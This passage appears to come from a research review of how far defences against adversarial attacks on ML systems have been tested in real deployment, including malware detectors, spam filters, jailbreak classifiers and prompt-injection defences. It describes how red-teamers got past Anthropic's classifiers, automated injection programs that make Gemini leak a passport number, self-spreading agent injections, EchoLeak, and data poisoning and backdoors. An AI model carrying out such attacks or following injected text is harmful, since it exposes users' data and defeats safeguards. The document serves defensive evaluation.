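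For resistance to attack, this evidence reaches level 2, an adaptive test in the laboratory. The attackers knew the design thoroughly, but they had also invented it, and outsiders might find something they missed. The defence now runs in Gmail, which could provide level 4 evidence, but the team gives no figures on side effects there except the delay per file. It does not report, for example, how many attachments are now misrouted. The team states that none of its attacks still work on the deployed system. It is unknown whether the change has affected real attackers. The team knew of very few cases in which criminals had used gradient methods against any product, so there may have been little effect to measure.

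Other users of Magika do not automatically get this protection. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) describes a faster public version that recognises more than 200 file types. It reports over a million downloads a month for the earlier release and does not mention resistance to attacks. An organisation that uses the public model to route suspicious files is exposed in the same way Gmail was before the change, because attackers can download the same parameters. The team has released code for the defence but not Google's training data, so anyone who wants a private, keyed version has to collect files and train it.

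### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Attackers can fool a malware detector more simply by adding harmless material to a file until it looks benign. This material does not stop the malware from working, so they can add as much as necessary. Spammers can do the same by padding a message with words common in legitimate mail.

A monotonic model is immune to this by construction, because adding a feature to a file can never lower its score. The simplest kind computes

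*score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ*

where each *x* is 1 if the file has a certain feature and 0 if not, and no weight *w* is negative. Suppose a detector blocks files that score 5 or more, and a piece of malware has suspicious features worth 4 and 3. In an ordinary model, the attacker could add five harmless features worth −1 each and bring the total down from 7 to 2. In a monotonic model there are no features with negative weights to add, so the score stays at 7 or goes up.

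The drawback is that a legitimate program's other features cannot offset its suspicious behaviour either. A legitimate installer, for example, may do several things that malware also does. To avoid blocking such programs, the developer has to set a higher threshold, so the detector misses more malware.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured this loss in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They trained a monotonic model on features that attackers can easily change in only one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program request an extra library function, but can't easily remove one that the malware needs. They dropped features that attackers can change at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. On more than a million programs, the model caught 62% of malware with a false positive rate of 1%. An ordinary model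 with unrestricted features had a higher detection rate, and the monotonic model's was about 13% lower, a difference they called the "cost of security".

Microsoft had its first monotonic models running in Defender's cloud service by the end of 2018. As expected, they caught less malware overall than the ordinary model, so Microsoft kept the ordinary model, ran the monotonic ones beside it, and used a further model to combine their outputs. By July 2019, when Microsoft described the results, it had three monotonic models, one of which was blocking malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

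This arrangement avoids most of the loss of detection that Incer and colleagues found, since the ordinary model still catches malware that the monotonic ones miss. It may also weaken the guarantee. Adding harmless features cannot lower a monotonic model's score, but it might lower the combined score if the combining model gives weight to an ordinary model that the attacker has fooled. Microsoft did not explain how it combines the scores.

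The figure of 200,000 devices comes closest of any from these three deployments to a measured effect on real attackers. The malware was real, the devices belonged to customers, and the word "uniquely" implies a comparison with Defender's other models. But Microsoft counted blocked files rather than prevented infections, and another layer of protection might have stopped some of the malware later. It gave no false positive rate, so some of the blocked files may have been harmless. It also did not report how many of the attackers had deliberately added harmless features. This is level 4 evidence without a measurement of the main side effect, false positives, and the device figure goes part of the way to level 5.

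Choosing features requires a judgement about what attackers find difficult, and that judgement can be wrong. Incer and colleagues let their model use digital signatures, reasoning that a malware author would struggle to get a program signed by a trusted body. Microsoft reported that several families of malware, including the LockerGoga ransomware, carried valid signatures, often because criminals had impersonated real businesses to get certificates. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore signatures.

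In July 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber appended strings of text from a video game to malware to evade CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that gave credit for harmless content. According to SC Media, the product then missed all ten of the most common malicious programs from that May. BlackBerry (2019) disputed that this was a universal bypass, saying it affected one component in certain circumstances, and issued a fix within days. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, regarded it as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution. Microsoft, apparently referring to the same attack, wrote that its monotonic models were key to preventing it. This follows from the mathematics for the monotonic score alone, but Microsoft published no test of Defender as a whole.

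Defender seems to have kept the approach. Microsoft's documentation still listed "adversary-hardened monotonic models" in July 2025, without new performance figures.

### What later research adds about monotonic detectors

Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues at the antivirus company Kaspersky also used monotonic models to monitor programs as they ran. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), they trained models on 2.9 million logs of program activity from the company's own test environment. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random malicious program as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With complete logs, the ordinary model scored 0.999998 and the best monotonic one 0.993811, so the monotonic model put such pairs in the wrong order roughly 3,000 times as often.

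The ranking reversed when the models had to classify programs continuously and could stop them at any moment. The ordinary model's score fell to 0.51, little better than chance, because harmless programs often looked suspicious until later activity indicated otherwise. The monotonic model's score did not change. The test used logs recorded in a laboratory, not customers' computers, and Kaspersky's researchers did not report a deployment.

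A monotonic model can still fail if its features do not behave as its developers assume. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a feature that records what proportion of a file's text consists of a certain character. The attacker cannot easily delete that text, but can reduce the proportion by adding other text. A count of the character would be safe, because adding text cannot lower it. Certified defences usually cover only changes up to a certain size, which is little use against malware because attackers can add as much as they like. With suitable features, a monotonic detector can be certified without a size limit, but the guarantee covers only the kinds of change that its developers have allowed for.

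Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector fully robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic model on suitably transformed features. If so, developers seeking full robustness cannot avoid monotonicity and can only look for better features, which might reduce the loss in detection.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) compared detectors on 224,965 Android apps that had appeared on Google Play between 2021 and 2024. The simulated attackers could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. The strongest attack, which was white-box, succeeded against at least 95% of the malware that ordinary detectors had caught, except in one case, where it succeeded against 64%. None of the attacks got past a monotonic detector.

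The monotonic constraint still reduced performance considerably. Herzog and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A monotonic model of the kind Incer and colleagues proposed scored 23.9 out of 100, compared with 38.1 for a similar model without the constraint. MalSets, the detector Herzog and colleagues built, is also monotonic but scored 38.4, about the same as the older unconstrained model. It does better than the earlier monotonic model partly because it can interpret features that did not exist when it was trained, and partly because it keeps the strongest signs of malware instead of adding up many weak ones. Without the constraint, MalSets would have scored 48.1, so robustness still lowered its score by a fifth.

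When Herzog and colleagues applied the constraint only to the last layer of an older neural network, its score fell from 37.5 to 17.5 and the white-box attack still succeeded every time. Even a fully monotonic detector offers no guarantee against an attacker who removes or disguises the malicious parts of an app, and it does not prevent poisoning. All of this is level 2 evidence, and MalSets has no reported deployment.

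### RETVec in Gmail's spam filter

Spammers also disguise words that could identify their messages as spam by misspelling them, inserting invisible characters, or replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet. People can still read the message, but a filter that relies on a fixed vocabulary may no longer recognise the words.

Google developed RETVec for this problem. It changes how a filter turns words into numbers (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *RETVec*). The program takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one as a 24-digit binary code, which can represent any character in any language. A small neural network then condenses these 384 digits into 256 numbers. The developers trained the network to give similar numbers to two versions of the same word, and most of the versions had characters deleted, inserted, substituted or swapped. A spam classifier that has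 learned to associate a word with spam should therefore also do so with a misspelling of it.

In laboratory tests on news articles, reviews and short commands, classifiers using RETVec were slightly more accurate than those using the usual methods. They were up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained typos, and over 10% less susceptible to attacks that alter characters. Laboratory tests like these are common for text classifiers, but Google also reported results from Gmail.

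Google (2023) replaced the corresponding part of Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec during a year of internal testing. The spam detection rate rose by 38% and the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. The classifier also needed 83% less time on Google's specialised AI chips, mainly because RETVec let Google use a smaller model. These results are unusual because most defences make a system slower or less accurate.

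Google gave only relative changes, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%. If this and the 38% describe the same set of messages, the old version caught about 32% of the spam and the new one about 44%. Those rates are far too low for Gmail's whole spam filter, so the figures probably describe one classifier, perhaps on difficult messages that other checks had not settled.

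It is also unclear how much of the gain came from resistance to disguised words. RETVec handles many languages well and changes the model around it, and either could improve detection of spam that contains no disguised words. Google did not publish a test that separated disguised spam from the rest, which would show how much the defence itself contributed. RETVec offers no particular protection against padding a message with innocent words, which monotonic models are designed to resist.

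RETVec reached level 4, with detection, false positives and computing use measured on a live service. It also has some level 5 evidence, because the spam came from real spammers and the new version stopped more of it than the old one. The evidence doesn't cover how the spammers responded. They can send messages to their own accounts, see which ones arrive and adjust, so results from the first year may not hold in the second.

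In November 2025, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA described work on another possible deployment, running models trained by "adversarial learning" on live traffic fast enough to protect large companies in real time. Microsoft's research manager for the project said that the method works in production only when speed and accuracy improve together, and credited NVIDIA's software with making this possible. Greater speed removes one obstacle to deployment, but it is not evidence that the models stop more attacks.

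## Have defences for language models and agents been tested on live traffic?

Anthropic ran one defence against jailbreaks in a month-long shadow deployment on live traffic, which showed how many requests it would refuse and how much computing it would need. The evidence that it resists attack comes from paid testers. The evidence on prompt injection is further from real use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish success rates for simulated attacks, and the satellite communications company Viasat has put a defence into service but measured it in internal tests. None of these results compares real attackers' success with and without the defence.

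### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in some field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on these because a non-expert trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need correct, detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong. A jailbreak that works on only one question would help such a person much less.

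The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but block explanations of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for each rule. The developers translate and rephrase these samples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them, then train the classifiers on the results and a large pool of harmless material. If a new danger appears, they can add a rule and generate more samples.

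The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Because a chatbot displays its answer as it writes, the answer classifier ran after every token (a word or part of a word). It estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold.

### The first version's two sets of results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on the task, based on usage logs. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's.

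One participant appeared to succeed, but an investigation found that the classifier had correctly flagged the answers. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through before the system stopped. Tests of the classifier alone would have missed this fault, which is a good reason to test attacks on the complete system.

The prototype refused far too many ordinary requests to be used in a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a second set of classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The system refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

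The thousands of hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase in refusals come from different systems. The system that withstood human attackers was too strict for commercial use. The system with the 0.38-point increase had its resistance tested automatically. That test included jailbreaks held back from training, but it did not let an attacker revise them in response to the classifiers. The evidence for this second system is level 1 for resistance and level 3 for side effects.

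### How attackers got between the two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers in Anthropic's continued testing found two ways past the previous generation of classifiers. One was to scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble it, which got the request past the prompt classifier. The other was to have the model disguise its answer, for instance with innocent code words, which got the answer past the answer classifier. The classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, so neither could use the information available to the other.

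Disguising a conversation also makes the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it took a test of difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. An attacker using either one would therefore get less reliable technical help. But the large difference between the two suggests that another attack could reduce accuracy less.

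The fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that produced it. A code word that looks innocent in the answer alone looks much more suspicious next to the instruction to use it. The exchange classifier did better against red-teamers, but it cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced because a larger model had to read every answer.

### A cheap check on everything and a costly check on a little

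The production system reduces computation by using a cascade of two classifiers. The first needs very little compute and screens every exchange, while the second needs more and examines only the exchanges that the first flags. The first classifier can be set to flag too many exchanges, because a false alarm at that stage uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal.

Anthropic uses a linear probe for the low-compute classifier. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of internal values for every token. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. This takes very little extra computing because the model has already produced the values. In an example Cunningham and colleagues give using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while running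 a small separate model takes about 8 billion.

Training the probe posed a problem, because each example has one label for the entire exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and then diverge, one into dangerous instructions and the other into a history lesson. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight in training proportional to

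*e^(score)*

so that a token with a score of 3 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −5. The probe can then treat the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty, and it learns mainly from the passages that look most dangerous. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, to stop a single alarming word from triggering the probe.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two:

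*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their rankings agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

Anthropic ran the cascade on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in shadow mode, flagging exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Roughly 110 exchanges therefore reached the second stage for each one flagged.

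| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found by red-teamers | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

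The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute used by the previous generation of classifiers, not by the language model. If those classifiers added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the first published version did, the new system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the percentage depends on the size of the protected model.

Most of the saving comes from replacing the first stage. In the cascade without a probe, a small language model processed all traffic in the first stage and accounted for about 77% of the cost, while the second stage handled about 10% of traffic. Removing the first stage's cost lowers the total from 27.8 to about 6.4, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% lowers it further to 3.5.

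The new design explains less of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the cascade, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the system caught, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about toxins or pathogens. Used alone, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist or microbiologist might therefore be refused much more often than once in 2,000 requests, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report a rate for such users.

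### How much harder is the new system to break?

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to find one method that would make the production system answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teamers found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but it did not get answers to all eight questions. Against the previous generation, they had found four methods that did, in 27 hours on average.

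These counts favour the new system, but they are small. Assuming that discoveries are independent, red-teamers making 198,000 queries would find at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time if the new system were exactly as breakable as the previous generation, and about half the time if it were exactly as breakable as the cascade without a probe. The protected model, the questions and the bounty payments also changed between tests. The evidence that the new system is harder to break than the previous one is therefore weak, although the large reduction in compute is well established.

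Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody in the programme found one. The production system's clean record on universal jailbreaks comes from the same kind of programme, so it does not rule out success by equally capable attackers. Anthropic did arrange for various versions of the classifiers to be attacked by several outside bodies, including the British and American government institutes for AI security and the research group FAR.AI.

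On the scale in the first section, the production system reaches level 2 for resistance to attack and level 3 for side effects. Few other defences for language models have been measured on both in the same version. The classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction and do not protect against prompt injection, where the injected request may look like ordinary office work.

### Eight defences for Gemini

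Google DeepMind has an automated system that attacks each version of its Gemini models with prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test. A user mentions a passport number in a conversation, then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker wrote that message to make Gemini send the number back by email or put it in the shared calendar entry. The attacker has not seen the conversation, so one injection must work on many users. An injection's success rate is the share of new simulated conversations in which Gemini gives the information away.

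Three programs wrote the injections. In Actor-Critic, one model drafts an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by how likely Gemini was to comply with the last draft. Beam Search adds random characters to a blunt request and keeps any that make compliance more likely. TAP uses only Gemini's responses and repeatedly rewrites the attempts that came closest to succeeding. In every scenario, at least one of the three succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to produce.

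Shi and colleagues then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four of them alter what the model reads:

- examples of prompt injection, placed before the untrusted text;
- spotlighting, which here marks the untrusted text;
- paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the untrusted text;
- a warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information.

The other four defences are meant to detect attacks. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of random characters. In self-reflection, Gemini itself checks whether an attack has taken place. The last two detectors use a separate model. One compares Gemini's response with the untrusted text to see whether Gemini followed instructions in it. The other compares the response with the user's request to see whether the user could plausibly have wanted that response.

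The first round used injections written for the undefended model. Most defences helped only moderately, but the warning helped much more. Shi and colleagues set the perplexity filter to block 1% of harmless texts, a false-alarm rate they already considered high, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The filter looks for gibberish, which only Beam Search produces, while the other two programs write fluent English.

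In the second round, the programs attacked each defended model directly. Eight defences and three programs made 24 pairings, and in 16 of them the new injections did at least as well as the old ones. This agrees with what Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later found for other defences, although here the new injections did worse in the other eight pairings. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacking program a misleading signal without making the model any safer, as the image classifiers with spoiled gradients did. A tester should therefore try both kinds of injection and report whichever works better. All 24 pairings were tested in a single scenario, the theft of a passport number through the calendar, because running every combination would have taken too much computing.

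The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, but a user may want it to, for instance when asking it to send a passport number to an airline. An agent that refuses such requests can more easily achieve a low attack success rate, but it is less useful.

### Training Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions

Google used the attack programs to prepare training data for its next model, Gemini 2.5. The developers used the programs' best injections as templates for thousands more, which they placed in simulated conversations. To get an example of the right behaviour for each one, they ran the older model with the warning in place and kept the responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through email but none through the calendar, so that the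 developers could use calendar attacks to test whether the training carried over to a new tool.

| Target and attack program | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

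Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, which is in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). But attackers can choose a method that works better than average. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar, and it needed no more queries to find its best injections than it had against Gemini 2.0. The training nearly eliminated attacks that use random characters but did much less against fluent ones. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability may be part of the reason, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

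A static test made the new model look much more secure than it was. On 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have reached the wrong conclusion about the new model if they had relied on this test alone.

Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the success rate of TAP attacks through the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning also held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario a few sentences in the prompt gave more protection than the training did. However, the training left the model useful, as Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people vote on the quality of answers. The warning would interfere with legitimate requests.

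Google ran all these tests on the model alone, without the further safeguards its products add. The tests also left out query limits and the risk of being noticed, both of which a real attacker might face. The results are solid level 2 evidence about two models from 2024 and 2025, but they don't show how often the same injections would work on somebody using Gemini to read email.

### A voting committee at Viasat

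Companies sometimes use a language model as a judge to score or rank text. Anyone who supplies text to the judge can try to influence the verdict. Viasat had this problem with a system that ranks recommendations and takes in user reviews, since a review could contain instructions to the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis (Maloyan, 2026), describes the defence Viasat put into production. Three models from different developers (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) each give a verdict, and the majority decides. A separate filter tries to remove injected instructions from reviews before they reach the judges.

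To change the outcome, an attacker has to fool at least two of the three. If each judge has the same chance *p* of being fooled, and their mistakes are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

*3p² − 2p³*

With *p* at 20%, the committee's failure rate is about 10%. With *p* at 70%, it is about 78%, so voting raises the failure rate when most of the judges are weak. The judges' independence is also doubtful, because in Maloyan's own experiments up to 63% of successful attacks on one open model also worked on another.

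Maloyan reports that the committee cut the attack success rate at Viasat by 42 percentage points and increased response time by no more than 15%. The increase is small because the three models can work at the same time. The computing bill, however, grows in proportion to the number of models.

The deployment is real, and Viasat has certified it, but neither figure comes from live traffic. The 42 points come from Viasat's internal tests on its own data, and the 15% comes from a load test, in which engineers send artificial requests to see how a system performs. Maloyan does not give the attacks' success rate before or after, so it could have fallen from 45% to 3%, which would be excellent, or from 90% to 48%, which would leave the ranking easy to manipulate. The attacks included an adaptive program that Maloyan had written, but it is unclear whether the program attacked the whole committee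 or only single models.

Some of the gain may also come from better judges rather than from voting. In Maloyan's laboratory tests, attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven models. Gemma was the most vulnerable model tested, making the right decision under attack only about a quarter of the time. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models on the committee, but a company whose only judge is a weak model might get much of the benefit by switching to a stronger one, at a third of the price of a committee of three.

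### What developers report about their current agents

Developers now publish prompt-injection scores in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. These scores are more recent and much better than those in the studies of Gemini 2.5, but harder to interpret because each developer chooses its own attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, covers two models that power ChatGPT. In one test, Sol followed its higher-priority instructions 99.99% of the time when other text contradicted them. The more important test for agents used instructions hidden in outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives robustness scores of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, which imply that 2.87% and 4.20% of attacks succeeded.

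In the previous generation, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If OpenAI used the same test both times, the success rate has since fallen by about a quarter for Sol and risen for Luna, but OpenAI may have made the test harder in between. Luna is the version that people get for free, as Bao (2026) explains on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

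OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. Bao reports that the October tests also used GPT-Red. A model trained against one attacker may do worse against unfamiliar attacks, as Gemini 2.5 did when the attack programs adapted to it. OpenAI already has newer models, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

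Anthropic breaks down some of its results by type of agent task and number of attack attempts, and success rates vary greatly with both. VentureBeat reports the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only about a quarter.

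The later Claude Opus 5 did much better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and web browsing. According to The Decoder, attacks succeeded in none of the 129 browser test scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and typical of what attackers would try. The browser tests don't show whether Anthropic has fixed Opus 4.6's weakness in graphical interfaces.

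The security firm Gray Swan runs its own prompt-injection benchmark, so the results do not depend on a developer's choice of attacks. With 15 attempts allowed, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 2.6% against Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had held the best score before. These figures support the view that the newest models are considerably more resistant, although Anthropic selected which results to publish.

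Some of Anthropic's tests use something closer to a finished product. For its Chrome extension, which lets Claude operate a web browser, Anthropic tested the model alone, then with the safeguards it had at its first release, then with improved ones. The attacker was a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Testing the complete extension matters because customers use the model and the safeguards together. Anthropic has also run a live bug bounty in which people attack several kinds of agent for rewards. In all these cases the attackers still had permission, and users' data was not at risk.

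A developer with millions of users could also run its injection detector in shadow mode on the web pages and emails that its agents read, as Anthropic did with jailbreaks, and have people check a sample of what the detector flagged and what it passed. This would give a realistic false positive rate and a rough estimate of how common real injections are. Without these figures, it is hard to estimate from an attack success rate of 2% or 3% how many users attackers are likely to harm, because that number also depends on how often agents encounter attacks.

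Cross describes simulations in which OpenAI's red team found injections that made a compromised agent pursue the attacker's goal and also copy the injection into its emails, files and Slack messages, where other agents could read it. An attack that succeeds against 3% of agents could then reach many more people than the attacker wrote to.

### Failures in shipped products

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. It came to light in mid-2025. Cross explains that an email with hidden text could make Copilot send confidential data to an outsider. The recipient did not have to click on or approve anything, because Copilot processed the email in the background. Cross does not report that criminals ever used the vulnerability.

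EchoLeak followed the pattern that Google simulates for Gemini, in which the same assistant has access to untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out, but it affected a product that companies had already bought. Two common precautions, training staff not to click on suspicious links and showing a confirmation button only when a user asks for something, would not have helped. Restricting where the assistant can send data would have addressed the last step of the attack, whether or not the model detected the injection.

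A strong model does not prevent failures in the software around it. In May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. According to Cross, an injection could run unauthorised code by exploiting how the toolkit turned a model's output into commands. A robustness score for the model would not have revealed either flaw, because the error was in how the toolkit handled the output. An organisation that builds its own agent therefore has to test the finished system, including its permissions and connections to other software, even if the model's developer reports an attack success rate close to zero.

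## Have defences against poisoned training data been tested outside the laboratory?

Only a few defences against poisoned training data have been tested outside the laboratory, and only in part. Several public image datasets have adopted a check against tampered files, and researchers have measured how much harmless material it discards from real data. Defences for models trained across many phones have withstood strong attacks, but only in simulation. Programs that look for backdoors in finished models have done well on small models where researchers had planted them, but their developers have not reported a comparable test on a model used in a commercial product.

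Poisoning is harder to study in use than evasion. The operator of a spam filter soon hears from users if a new version lets more spam through. Poisoned data may enter a collection months before anyone trains a model on it, and a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, which may be years later or never. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a backdoored language model scored about the same on standard benchmarks as one trained on clean data.

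An operator can run a poisoning defence in shadow mode to measure how much harmless data it flags, but not how many poisoned examples it misses, because nobody knows which examples are poisoned. To measure misses, researchers have to poison a model themselves. Poisoning the initial training of a leading commercial model would require a second, very expensive training run, and nobody should release the resulting model. Researchers therefore use small models and simulations.

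### Training a model across many phones

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, applies them to the model and starts another round. Google has used this method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

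The server never sees the data, so it can't clean them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can feed them false data, or break into their software and alter the updates directly. Robust aggregation limits the damage by combining the updates so that no single device has much influence.

Suppose five devices propose changes to one parameter. Four honest devices propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a hostile one proposes −16. The ordinary mean is

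*(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 16) / 5 = −2.4*

so one device has reversed the direction of the change. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging:

*(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 0.97*

which is close to the honest devices' average of 1.0. The hostile device could propose something less extreme to avoid being dropped, but then it would move the average much less.

Norm-bounding is a simpler method that keeps every update but shrinks the large ones. If the overall size of an update, ‖u‖, exceeds a limit τ, the server replaces the update with

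*u × τ / ‖u‖*

In the example, a limit of 2 changes −16 to −2, and the mean becomes 0.4. The parameter still moves in the right direction, but by less than the honest devices' updates.

### How many hostile phones are realistic?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that researchers had been testing these defences against implausibly powerful attackers. In published attacks, researchers assumed that up to 25% of devices were hostile, which would be 250 million phones for an app with about a billion installations, such as Gboard. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which runs Gboard.

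Shejwalkar and colleagues considered it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of phones if the attacker only supplies false data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker alters updates, which requires control of the phone's software. Out of a billion phones, that is a million and 100,000. At their estimate of about $25 to buy a suitable phone, 100,000 phones would cost $2.5 million, before the cost of modifying and running them. A government could afford that, so their argument depends partly on attackers having little motive, since anyone who controlled so many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. They took the percentages from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not from observed attacks.

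They then simulated federated learning on three public datasets, divided among 1,000 to 34,000 devices, with the server choosing 25 or 50 devices in each round. The attackers wanted to make the model less accurate for everyone. They knew how the server combined updates and adapted their attacks to it. With plain averaging and no defence, the model's accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
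|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

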